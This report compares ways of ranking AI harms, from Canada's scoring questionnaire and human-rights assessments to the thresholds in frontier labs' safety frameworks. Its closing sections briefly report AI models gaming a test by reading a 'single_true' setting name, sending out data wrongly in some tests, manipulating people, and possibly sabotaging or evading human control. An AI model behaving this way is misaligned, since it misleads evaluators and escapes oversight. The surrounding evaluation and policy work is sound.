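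The total also conflicts with the Secretariat's description of the levels. The 2024 draft describes Level IV decisions as likely to have very high, irreversible and perpetual impacts on "some or all of" a list that includes health. The draft also describes the context and data at each level, but on harm alone the drug-safety tool belongs in Level IV, not in Level II, where its points place it and where no human has to make the final decision.

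The assumed points matter less than they may seem to. A system with the maximum score in the impact area and zero elsewhere would get 52 out of 169 points, or 31%, and fall in Level II, while one with zero in the impact area and the maximum everywhere else would get 69% and fall in Level III. No real system would score like either of these, but the second should not outrank the first.

### How the number of questions sets the weights

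A subject's weight in the total is easy to work out:

weight = maximum points on that subject ÷ maximum points on all subjects

The officials who maintain the tool set each question's points by its significance relative to other questions, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. But a subject's weight also depends on how many questions it has. In the 2025 wording, the impact area has one direct question about health and well-being and two about the environment, one on running the system and one on its decisions. If all three are worth 4 points, the environment counts for twice as much as health. The Secretariat probably didn't choose that weighting deliberately.

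Sixteen of the questions are about data, and they carry a third of all the points. Separate questions cover whether the system uses personal information, who receives it, how secret it is, who collected it and how many sources it comes from. A system that handles sensitive records will earn points on several of these, so the total counts much the same fact repeatedly. There are probably so many data questions because departments can answer them from existing paperwork, whereas the severity of harm to a person is hard to split into many questions.

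The weights also change when officials add questions on other subjects. In the earlier version, the impact area could earn 42 of 126 points, exactly a third. The Secretariat has since raised the impact area's maximum to 52, but its weight has fallen to 31% because the other areas grew faster. The system area alone went from no points to 17.

### Likelihood, scale and missing answers

The 2025 risk questions don't cover how probable a harm is. Departments state what an impact "could" or "may" be, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal mistake can get the same answer as a 90% chance.

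Some questions cover conditions that make harm more likely, such as biased training data or a heightened risk that criminals will exploit the system. These conditions add points to the score instead of multiplying the severity of the harm. Biased data therefore adds as many points for a system that issues fishing licences as for one that decides immigration cases, where the bias could do far more damage.

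No single interpretation of the points makes the whole sum a measure of expected harm. If the points were logarithms, as likelihood and severity levels are in a well-built risk matrix, adding them would correctly multiply likelihood by severity. But adding the health answer to the economic answer would then multiply one harm by the other, which makes no sense.

The assessment also leaves out the number of people affected. Departments report the proportion of their clients that a system covers, so a tool used on all 500 clients of one programme gets the same answer as a tool used on all 5 million clients of another.

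The Secretariat tells departments that don't know an answer to "select the lowest score option for the question", though a few questions, mostly on data, also offer "unsure" or "unknown". A department that has never studied how its system affects health can therefore score lower than one that has studied this and found a problem. NIST's optional advice on risks that are too hard to map takes the opposite approach.

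If a federal department used the invented company's assistant to screen job applicants, the questionnaire would cover risk A fairly well, because hiring is one of its listed types of decision. It would barely cover help with a biological attack or loss of trust in election information. The Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* limits the directive to systems that make or support administrative decisions, which are decisions that could affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests, so the questionnaire covers many kinds of harm but only from those systems.

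### A single trigger instead of a total

Microsoft's template produces no score. Staff describe the system's intended uses, the people it affects and the harms it might cause, largely in their own words. They also answer prompts about whether it is a "sensitive use". If it is, Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard requires them to report it to the company's Office of Responsible AI and follow any extra requirements that result. A risk of physical or psychological injury is one ground for calling a use sensitive. The drug-safety tool would go to review on that ground alone, however reassuring the other answers on the form were.

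A trigger is much cruder than a total in other ways. If Microsoft's staff also reported the grants tool, perhaps because a refused grant can close a business, the form would not show which of the two was worse. The reviewers would have to decide, and in a company with many sensitive uses they would face the same ranking problem with a shorter list. The trigger also depends on somebody recognising the harm, though Microsoft requires teams to check their systems against the definition at least once a year. Microsoft still uses the approach, and its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes a Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies team that advises on higher-risk projects, notably in healthcare and the sciences.

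Canada could combine the two methods by keeping its points and adding a rule that a "very high" answer on health or rights puts a system in Level III or above. The drug-safety tool would then need a human to make the final decision, and the grants tool would stay in Level II. Departments would have a new reason to answer "high" when they meant "very high", but a reviewer can challenge one decisive answer more easily than a total built from 65 answers.

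### What departments have published

Departments had published only 22 assessments by August 2024, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024), and nearly half came from the immigration department. The number has probably grown, since The Button Newsletter gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for older systems to comply with the revised directive. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) counts 409 systems at 42 federal bodies in the government's AI register. Many of those systems may need no assessment because they don't make decisions about clients, so the gap between 409 and 22 doesn't show how many departments broke the rules.

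It is harder to find out how the assessments are distributed across the four levels. Entries on the Open Government Portal, such as one for a border agency app that uses facial recognition, give the department and the dates but not the level, so a reader has to open each file. No public study seems to have had two teams score the same system independently, or to have checked whether scores bunch just below a boundary. The employment insurance model was three points short of a clear Level II, but a single case can't show anyone's motives. With 22 assessments and three boundaries, even a careful study could miss a good deal of manipulation.

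The Secretariat wrote a guide partly to "improve the consistency and quality of questionnaire responses", according to its *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* page, and one aim of its 2024 review was to clarify questions so that answers would match their intent. The Secretariat's *Complete the review checklist* also requires expert reviewers to consider whether errors in an assessment point to a different level. This check is useful, but the directive requires expert review only from Level II up. It therefore leaves out systems that a department's mistakes have put in Level I, and these are the systems whose scores are most likely to be too low.

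### The case for a fixed score

*The Government of Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, which officials wrote in 2018 while developing the tool, gives several reasons for impact assessments in general. They can inform decisions, help an organisation comply with the law, earn public confidence, and provide evidence of due diligence that may limit its liability. An organisation that wants to limit its liability has a reason to complete the form but little reason to score itself severely.

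With a fixed score, two departments that give the same answers get the same level and the same duties, and a manager can't argue a favoured project down a level without changing an answer. In testimony on openparliament.ca, Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, stressed the value of a standard assessment. In another passage on the site, Casovan said that departments wanted to know what standard their safeguards had to meet, but scoring did not provide one and nobody had developed one.

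The questionnaire is also quick. An earlier online version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, with about 80 questions, took at least 35 minutes. The current version has 106 questions and needs more preparation, but it is still far less work than writing probabilistic scenarios for every system. A department that had to write such scenarios for a mail-sorting tool might well do it badly or not at all.

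The best feature of Canada's assessment is that outsiders can audit it. Departments must publish their results, and the code is open source, so anyone can redo the arithmetic and object to a weight. Neither NIST nor ISO requires as much of the organisations that use their documents. But an auditor can only check that the score follows from the answers, which the department writes itself. The World Privacy Forum says tools from Dubai and Ghana also rely on self-assessment.

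The Montreal AI Ethics Institute objects to measuring impacts at all. A company might show that its face recognition model is no more than 10% less accurate for young Black women than for older white men, but that figure doesn't capture what repeated misrecognition does to a person or a community. The objection applies to some questions in Canada's tool more than others. The answer on health is at least a judgment about harm, while the security classification of the input data is a very indirect sign of it. The data area also carries more points than the impact area.

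In *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), AIGS Canada, a group concerned with advanced AI, asks for a different kind of evidence about the worst outcomes, namely scenario planning and mandatory safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The group compares these safeguards with those in nuclear power and aviation. The questionnaire is practical because it is fast, and requiring a safety case for every system would give up that speed. A requirement limited to systems for which a department answers "very high" on health would sacrifice much less speed and would cover the drug-safety tool despite its total of 60.

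## Assessments that keep rights and harms separate

Canada's questionnaire gave the same total to a tool that could let patients die and a tool that delayed grants, because a high score on one harm could make up for a low score on another. Human-rights assessments avoid this by examining each harm separately, which is also why they often don't produce a complete ranking.

### Severity first, likelihood second

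Most of these assessments go back to the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), a set of voluntary standards. A company that can't deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe, and with any that delay would make impossible to repair. Severity has three parts:

- Scale is how grave the harm is for those who suffer it.
- Scope is how many people it affects.
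- Irremediability is how hard it would be to restore them to their earlier situation.

Likelihood is not on the list. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, describes the usual practice in *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022). A team uses likelihood to help decide which issues to examine at all, then either disregards it or treats it as secondary to severity.

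For the invented company, this puts first C, which is help with a biological attack. Two million deaths are graver than any number of job refusals the hiring tool could cause, and nobody can undo them. It makes no difference that A is 9,000 times as likely. The company's risk matrix had put C last. But any such rule needs a minimum probability, and the UN principles don't set one.

The clause about delay can lead to a different priority. If an election is three months away, work on D, the loss of trust in election information, is only useful before the vote. The team could reasonably start with D without knowing how severe it is.

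Under the UN principles, giving a harm low priority also doesn't make it acceptable, unlike placing it in a green cell of a risk matrix. The company is still supposed to address it later, but a company that discovers new risks every month may never get to the harms it ranks last.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adapted this approach in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, published on 19 February 2026 according to the law firm Freshfields. The guidance keeps the three parts of severity and gives examples of each. An AI system that determines prison sentences can do grave harm to one person, a biased welfare system that cancels aid for thousands of families has a wide scope, and a chatbot that recommends self-harm can do irreparable damage.

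However, the OECD drops the rule that severity comes first. It makes the significance of a harm a function of both severity and likelihood and, like NIST, doesn't specify the function. It discusses a company with one unlikely but very severe risk, like C, and one very likely but milder risk, like A. The UN principles would rank the more severe risk first, but the OECD says the company should monitor both and respond to whichever it "considers most significant at that time".

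In return, the OECD expects a credible process for setting priorities and encourages companies to publish their reasons. OECD Watch, a civil society network, regrets in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* that the OECD's guidance fails to identify AI's many human and environmental risks. The criticism is fair, because a company that chooses both its list of harms and their order could credibly justify almost any ranking.

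### The Turing Institute's risk index

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, asked the Turing Institute to design an assessment covering human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The institute's 2022 proposal began with a long questionnaire and gave each possible harm a number:

risk index = gravity + number of people affected + likelihood

Gravity runs from 1 for minor harm to 4 for catastrophic harm, which includes deaths and the collapse of democratic life. Likelihood also runs from 1 to 4. The number of people adds 0.5 for up to 10,000 people and another 0.5 for each tenfold increase, up to a maximum of 2 for more than a million. An index of 5 or less is low, 5.5 to 6 is moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 is high, and 8 or more is very high.

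The invented company might get these results:

| Risk | Gravity | People | Likelihood | Index | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: biased screening | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 | very high |
| B: leak of records | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | moderate |
| C: biological attack | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 | high |
| D: loss of trust | 2 to 4 | 2 | unsure | none | none |

The figure for people is the same in every row because it comes from a single question about how many people the whole system could affect. The number of people each harm affects therefore makes no difference when comparing the harms of one system, and 20,000 refused applicants get the same figure as two million deaths.

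The institute adds the levels because they are roughly logarithmic, and cites Levine's work on risk matrices. But adding them without weights works only if one point represents the same multiple on every scale. A full point on the people scale represents a hundredfold increase, while a full point on the likelihood scale separates "likely" from "very likely", which can't differ by nearly that much. As a result, frequent harms like A score too high.

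The institute handles uncertain answers better than Canada's questionnaire does. A team that answers "unsure" gets no index, and the institute tells it to consult experts and the people affected before going any further with the project. In Canada, a department that doesn't know an answer usually picks the lowest score and continues.

The institute intended the index as a rough guide to how much consultation and risk management a system needs, not as a final ranking. The highest index among a system's harms set that amount. The institute acknowledged that no predetermined order puts one human right above another, and it ruled out reducing human rights risks to cost-benefit analysis. In the full assessment that followed, severity would come first and likelihood second at most. A team could therefore rank A first in the opening stage and C first in the full assessment.

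### What the Council of Europe adopted

The index did not survive. An undated draft by the Council of Europe's secretariat kept gravity, scope and likelihood as the things to measure but left the formula for combining them to each state. The final version, in the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), leaves that choice to authorities or project teams. HUDERIA is voluntary guidance for governments and companies, and it has four elements:

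1. **Context-based risk analysis.** The team describes the system, looks for conditions that make harm more likely, and maps the possible effects on each right, on democracy and on the rule of law. It then decides whether the system needs further assessment, and whether anyone should build it at all.
2. **Stakeholder engagement.** The team works out who is most at risk and has least influence, considers its own blind spots, and consults the people affected.
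3. **Risk and impact assessment.** For each harm, the team asks how it could come about, then judges its scale, scope, reversibility and probability.
4. **Mitigation plan.** The team prefers avoiding a harm to reducing it, reducing it to restoring people afterwards, and restoring people to paying them compensation.

The team repeats the process as the system and its surroundings change. The resulting table lists each harm, the area it affects, the outcome of its assessment and the planned response, with no row for a total.

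HUDERIA handles scope much better than the old index. The team estimates scope separately for each harm, including how long the effects last and whether several systems together could do more damage than one. The Council of Europe suggests that any method for combining the variables should account for both grave harms to a few people and slight harms to many and, for democracy, widespread and long-lasting effects.

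But HUDERIA contains no rule for deciding between A and C. When a team has to set priorities, it should consider the "relative probability and severity of the impacts", and it may use a formula, a risk matrix or a written judgment. The invented company could follow HUDERIA, use its old five-by-five matrix, and put C last again. The secretariat's draft had promised a uniform approach and stated that all potential harms to rights must be effectively addressed, even if some took priority. Under the final text, the team considers "whether and, if so, how" it can mitigate the harms.

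### Article 27 and a matrix for each right

The EU has made a similar assessment compulsory for some organisations. Article 27 of the AI Act requires certain deployers (organisations that use an AI system) to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before putting a high-risk system into service. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, the duty falls mainly on public bodies and private providers of public services, but it also covers credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses the invented company's hiring tool would not have to do one, although risk A is the kind of harm the assessment is meant to catch.

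Under Article 27, a deployer describes how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system could affect, what specific harms they face, who will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong. It then notifies the market surveillance authority. The deployer doesn't have to give a score or compare one right with another.

Under the amended text in *Article 27 fundamental rights impact assessment for high risk AI systems*, the European Commission's AI Office must produce an official template questionnaire that simplifies compliance for deployers, who may reuse parts of a data protection assessment. After lawmakers adopted the amendments in June 2026, *AI Impact Assessment Template* from Aona, a company that sells compliance tools, still described the official template as under development. If the office assigns points to its questions, it will face the same problem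 as the Canadian officials, whose weights depended partly on how many questions they wrote about each subject.

In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, the legal scholar Mantelero (2024) proposes a model that assesses the risk to each right separately. The assessor rates likelihood from the probability of harm and the share of people exposed, and severity from the gravity of the harm and the effort needed to reverse it. A matrix combines the two ratings into a level of risk for that right. Mantelero opposes merging these levels into one score because each right has its own legal protection, and a low risk to privacy can't make up for a high risk to life.

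Rating each right separately would have kept the fatal errors of the Canadian drug-safety tool visible. But the problems of risk matrices remain within each right. C could still be rated moderate for the right to life if the matrix let a very low likelihood offset a very high severity. Readers may also still assume that a "high" for privacy is as bad as a "high" for equality.

### The AI Act's ranking by use

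In the AI Act, EU lawmakers also set a ranking themselves instead of leaving it to companies. They sorted AI systems into tiers, mostly by what people use them for.

| Tier | Examples | Main duties | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | social scoring, harmful manipulation | do not sell or use | 2 February 2025 |
| High-risk uses | hiring, exams, credit scoring, border control | risk management, good data, human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
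| High-risk products | AI safety components in lifts or toys | largely the same | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency | chatbots, deepfakes | tell people that AI is involved | 2 August 2026 |
| The rest | spam filters | none specific to the tier | |

Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation 2026/1744 delayed the duties for listed high-risk uses by 16 months without changing them. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding of high-risk systems and argues that the changes mostly provided more time.

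A list of uses has advantages. Lawmakers who answer to voters decided that a CV-sorting tool needs more care than a spam filter, and a company can't reverse that decision by adjusting its own severity scale. The lawmakers also didn't need a common unit of harm, because putting two uses in the same tier only means that both deserve the same duties.

They can also change the list, but more slowly than a company's risk team, which could move an app to the top of its own list in an afternoon. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release, announces Parliament's approval of a ban on "nudifier" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people. The original Act was almost two years old by then.

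The bigger limitation is that many harms don't belong to a use. Of the invented company's four risks, only A fits neatly, because hiring is a listed use:

- B can happen to any system that stores records. A leak from a chatbot in the transparency tier exposes as many people as a leak from a high-risk system of the same size. The EU leaves most of this to data protection law.
- C is misuse. Nobody sells an assistant for the purpose of biological attacks, so its intended use will never put it in a tier for that reason. As the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing, explains, the Act regulates general-purpose models according to their capabilities instead. Those models have a separate set of duties and a code of practice.
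- D is covered if somebody designs a system to influence votes. A general assistant that repeats false stories about an election has no such purpose, and neither do a thousand small systems that together leave voters unsure what to believe.

The Act also doesn't rank systems within a tier. A company with a biased hiring tool and a faulty exam-marking tool has two high-risk systems, and the Act doesn't specify which to repair first.

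### A partial order

The table below applies the UN criteria to the four risks to show how far a team can rank them without combining different harms. It assumes that D would affect 30 million voters.

| Risk | Harm to each person | People affected | Can anyone repair it? | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | a lost chance of a job | 20,000 | partly, by reopening applications | 90% |
| B | exposure of private records | 2 million | hardly, as copies spread | 20% |
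| C | death | 2 million | no | 1 in 10,000 |
| D | unclear, but far less than death | 30 million | perhaps, over years | unknown |

One harm dominates another if it is at least as bad on every criterion and worse on at least one. This test needs no weights. On the three criteria for severity, C dominates both A and B. A is graver than B for each person, but B affects more people, so neither dominates the other. D affects the most people, but A and C are graver for each person and B is harder to repair, so the test cannot rank D against any of them.

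Mathematicians call this a partial order, meaning that only some pairs are ranked. Four risks have 24 possible orders, and 8 of them are consistent with what the team has established. If the team adds likelihood as a fourth criterion, C no longer dominates anything, because A and B are both more likely, and all 24 orders are possible again.

The team might try to fill the gaps by going by likelihood wherever severity gives no answer. This looks like a faithful reading of "severity first, likelihood second", but it can go badly wrong. Suppose the team puts the probability of D at 1%:

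- C comes before A, because it is more severe.
- A comes before D, because severity doesn't rank them and A is more likely.
- D comes before C, because severity doesn't rank them and D is more likely.

The ranking is circular because a tie-breaking rule is being applied to harms that are unranked, not tied. True ties couldn't cause this, because if D were exactly as severe as both A and C, then A and C would also be equally severe, and likelihood would decide the order of all three pairs.

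Even with a complete ranking, the company wouldn't know how to divide ten engineers. If C ranks first, it could get all ten, or six, or just enough that the next engineer would be more useful elsewhere.

### Choosing without a total

The dominance test is more useful when a team applies it to plans instead of risks. Suppose the company has three plans for its ten engineers, all with the same effect on D.

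| Plan | Expected wrongful refusals | Expected people exposed | Chance of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 400,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 2 | 9,000 | 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 3 | 9,000 | 150,000 | 1 in 15,000 |

The team can discard plan 3, because plan 2 is better on two counts and no worse on the other. They can do this without deciding how refusals compare with leaks. In practice, this method could remove many bad plans, but it doesn't settle the choice between plans 1 and 2.

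A company can also rank risks within each right. Privacy specialists can compare one leak with another far more confidently than they can compare a leak with a death, so a company with fifty risks might end up with a short, reliable list for each right. But the invented company's risks concern equality, privacy, life and free elections. Each is at the top of its own list, and the company still has to divide its engineers among the four lists.

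Some multi-criteria methods go further while limiting how far one criterion can make up for another. The best known are the ELECTRE methods, which the French mathematician Bernard Roy began developing in the 1960s. Roughly, one risk outranks another if it passes two tests:

1. It is at least as bad on enough of the criteria, counting each by its importance.
2. It doesn't fall so far behind on any single criterion that a veto applies.

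If the team weights the four columns equally and requires three of them for one risk to outrank another, C outranks A and B, while A and B stay unranked against each other. If the team adds a veto whenever one risk is more than 1,000 times as likely as the other, C no longer outranks either, because A is 9,000 times as likely as C and B is 2,000 times as likely.

The veto is attractive because no advantage elsewhere can override it. But the team still chose the importance of each column, the number required and the veto. C did well partly because the UN principles split severity into three parts, which gave severity three votes and likelihood one. Methods of this type can also produce circular rankings, as majority voting can.

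The remaining option is deliberation, which the OECD and the Council of Europe both favour. It suits harms that are on a par, but consulting the people affected introduces its own bias. Job applicants can come to a meeting and describe what a wrongful refusal did to them, whereas the victims of C could be anyone alive, and D may have no identifiable victims. A team that listens carefully to the people who attend may well hear most about A.

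Economists commonly object that any choice about a budget implies weights, whether or not anyone states them. Plan 1 has 3,000 fewer refusals than plan 2 and 300,000 more people exposed. A team that picks plan 1 has acted as if one refusal were at least as bad as 100 exposures. At the company's earlier prices of $10,000 per refusal and $100 per exposure, the two plans tie. If the weights are there anyway, it seems better to write them down.

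The objection is right about the arithmetic but slightly overstated. One choice gives only a limit, here "at least 100", not an exact exchange rate between the harms. The team may also have chosen for reasons other than how bad the harms are. Its own tool refuses the applicants, whereas criminals would carry out the leak, and many people think a company should stop causing harm before it guards against harm by others. And if the two plans are on a par, picking one doesn't commit the team to thinking it is better.

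The arithmetic matters more over a series of decisions. Suppose that this year the team prevents 1,000 refusals but exposes 150,000 more people, and that next year it prevents 50,000 exposures but causes 1,000 more refusals. Each decision may have had good reasons, but together they leave the number of refusals unchanged and expose 100,000 more people, which is worse however the two harms are weighed. A team that refuses to set weights in advance can still calculate the limits its past choices imply for those weights, and ask for an explanation when the limits conflict.

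## AI company frameworks built on thresholds for severe harm

The large AI developers avoid most of these comparisons by giving a few severe harms a policy of their own. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish one, usually called a frontier safety framework ("frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day). Their lists of harms differ, but the policies work in much the same way:

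1. The developer chooses a few extremely severe harms, such as an engineered pandemic.
2. It works out how an AI model could help to cause each one.
3. It describes what a model would have to be able to do. This is a capability threshold.
4. It tests its models for that capability.
5. If a model crosses the threshold, the developer adds safeguards before release or, at the highest thresholds, stops development until it has them.

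The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that responsible scaling policies were originally meant to give a company's staff a strong reason to build protections quickly. The company would publicly declare certain models unsafe to train without those protections. The essay is by someone who developed the idea in 2023 with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

Each harm has its own threshold, so a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another. OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published with the model on 3 September 2026, rates Astra Critical for cyberattacks, High for biological and chemical weapons, and below High for self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. Averaging these ratings would have given a result near High, but under the framework the cyber rating alone obliged OpenAI to add safeguards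 even for use inside the company.

### How a capability test works

For biology, a model is High if it can give people with only basic training more help in creating known threats than the tools of 2021 could. It is Critical if it can help an expert create a new threat as dangerous as the worst known ones, or carry out the whole process without a human.

OpenAI believes that a lack of practical laboratory skill is a main obstacle for novices trying to build a weapon. It can't ask novices to build one, so it compares models with experts on four sets of related questions.

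| Test | Score that suggests High | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts three of the four test results as above the mark. The know-how test is one of the three only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, since a model may be able to answer questions it refuses. OpenAI also thinks that two of the tests may now be too easy to be informative, and that laboratory studies with real people could change the conclusion. It rated Astra High as a precaution.

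None of these numbers is a probability or a count of deaths. With a capability test, a developer can act without an estimate like the invented company's 1 in 10,000 for C (help with a biological attack). But the developer has to assume that a model that answers laboratory questions better than most experts could really help a novice.

(Tests can also go wrong in odd ways. In an older protein test, the model had to find which of five candidates would bind to a target, without knowing how many did. Some versions of the model worked out that there was only one from the name of a software setting, which included the phrase "single_true".)

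### OpenAI's entry test

Before a harm can have a threshold, it has to get onto the list. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** somebody can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
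- **Net new:** nobody could have caused it, at that scale or for that cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to undo it.

Four of OpenAI's five criteria come from Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, which OpenAI credits as a partial source. The 2025 version of Meta's framework did not separately require that a harm be measurable.

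The invented company's four risks would do roughly as follows.

| Criterion | A: biased screening | B: leak of records | C: biological attack | D: loss of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | not at this severity | not at this severity | yes | perhaps |
| Measurable | yes | partly | yes, indirectly | hardly |
| Severe | no | no | yes | no agreed figure |
| Net new | arguable | no | yes | arguable |
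| Instantaneous or irremediable | partly | yes | yes | probably not |

Only C meets the threshold. At the company's own prices, A would need 20 million wrongful refusals to reach $200 billion, and B would need to expose 2 billion people. Even if both prices were a hundred times too low, each harm would total only $20 billion. The threshold is high enough to exclude A and B at almost any reasonable price. This is an advantage over the risk matrix, where a hundredfold error could reverse the ranking.

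The "net new" criterion is easier to dispute. Recruiters rejected people unfairly long before 2021, but no single recruiter did so for thousands of employers at once. If scale counts, the harm from a widely used hiring model could well be net new.

The framework may still help with B. OpenAI doesn't track leaks themselves, but it tracks a model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, which a thief might use to get the records. Safeguards against cyberattacks would then protect privacy even though no one had ranked it.

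The list does not include likelihood, and "plausible" sets no minimum probability. OpenAI still has some discretion, because it says it tracks capabilities that present a "real risk" of severe harm.

A risk must meet all five criteria to be tracked, so even an enormous harm can be left out for failing one. A nuclear explosion would clearly be severe, but in 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked list to a research category, for which it develops threat models and tests. It explained that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that fissile material and equipment are hard to get.

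### How persuasion left the list and partly returned

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also tracked persuasion. OpenAI dropped that category in 2025 because it did not meet the framework's criteria, in particular the definition of severe harm, and because many of the problems need society-wide solutions. OpenAI now addresses persuasion through its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave), a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

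The blogger thezvi disputes this argument in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replying that a need for society to act doesn't excuse the company from acting too. The post quotes the old Critical threshold, which was a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. Such a model could surely do severe harm, since its user could try to use it to persuade a general or a central banker. OpenAI's decision is easier to defend as a judgment about the models of 2025 than about persuasion in general, but thresholds are meant to prepare for models that don't exist yet.

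Persuasion has since returned in a different document, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. This legal-compliance policy lists "harmful manipulation", including election interference, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The other three have tiers that describe what a model at each level can do, but manipulation has only a paragraph, in which OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it.

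That preference is reasonable because an influence operation may involve hundreds of accounts that post the same story, and OpenAI can see that pattern in its users' activity but not in a test of one model. However, monitoring sets no point at which OpenAI would have to hold back a model.

### Different companies, different catastrophes

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives no figure for a catastrophe. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, the term has its "plain meaning" and covers risks such as threats to human existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. The policy has thresholds for four situations:

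- a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons;
- a model can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19;
- people rely heavily on AI systems that could, if misaligned (that is, pursuing goals their developers didn't intend), commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely;
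- a model can automate or dramatically accelerate research in fields such as weapons, energy or AI itself.

The last two have no death toll. Anthropic treats them as dangerous because of what they could lead to, and OpenAI's framework treats self-improvement the same way. They don't fit the usual idea of severity, because faster AI research is harmful only if it leads to some other harm.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1, has separate capability levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks and for harmful manipulation. Another section covers AI research and misalignment, and includes a level for stealth and situational awareness (a model's understanding of its own circumstances). *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 update, finds it an improvement overall but criticises its thin section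 on governance and its reliance on the company's internal judgment.

Google DeepMind (2025) added the manipulation level in September 2025, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. Google DeepMind (2026) describes the experiments the company uses to measure manipulation. Researchers record participants' attitudes, then randomly assign each person to use no AI, talk to a model without explicit instructions to steer people, or talk to a model with such instructions. Afterwards, the researchers measure attitudes again and observe how participants behave. They examine how well the manipulation works and how readily the model attempts it.

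So manipulation is at least partly measurable, although Google DeepMind also calls its level exploratory. The experiment can show that a model changed a participant's mind, but not what a million such conversations do to an election. It would also miss D if the cause were an assistant that got facts wrong without trying to steer anyone.

Meta's 2025 framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta would stop developing a model if it would uniquely enable one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios and no safeguard could prevent this. If a model gave significant help with a scenario but did not make it possible, Meta would not release the model until the company had reduced the risk.

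Lawmakers and regulators also list risks for developers to address. Independent experts drafted the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must always assess four named risks. They must also consider other possible risks, including those to privacy, non-discrimination, public mental health and democratic processes, but need to assess these fully only if they find them "systemic". California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk.

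| Source | Main dangers covered | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | handled elsewhere |
| Anthropic | chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | no threshold of its own |
| Google DeepMind | weapons of all four kinds, cyberattacks, AI research, misalignment | exploratory level |
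| Meta, 2025 | chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | not covered |
| EU Code of Practice | weapons of all four kinds, cyberattacks, loss of control | one of the four named risks |
| SB 53 | help with weapons of all four kinds, unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes, evading human control | not covered |

The size of the harm each threshold requires matters as much as the kind. An AI-assisted attack that killed 200 people would count as catastrophic under SB 53, which sets its threshold at 50 people killed or seriously injured, but would not be "severe harm" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI and Anthropic each address SB 53's definition in a document separate from their own framework.

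### Where the other harms go

The companies' frameworks set no thresholds for discrimination, privacy harms or dependence on chatbots. Anthropic says its Usage Policy and research on societal impacts address concerns other than catastrophe. According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page, the company uses its framework alongside Google's AI Principles. OpenAI studies bias and emotional wellbeing outside the Preparedness Framework, and laws on hiring and data protection apply to everyone.

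OpenAI does address these harms. For Astra, it simulated long conversations with users who were becoming emotionally reliant on the model and measured what share of the replies broke its policies. Under its stricter rules for teenagers, the model should not engage in romantic role play with them or present itself as a replacement for real relationships. OpenAI also gave the model workplace tasks designed to provoke mistakes. Under the default rules about asking users for confirmation, Astra wrongly sent out data in 4.5% of the relevant tests, compared with 8.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

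The consequences of a bad result differ. OpenAI reports these scores mainly as improvements on the previous model. The Preparedness Framework would not have required OpenAI to delay Astra if it had leaked more data than its predecessor, whereas a High rating in biology brings a fixed set of duties. The invented company might have excellent tests for A and B and still release the assistant whatever the results.

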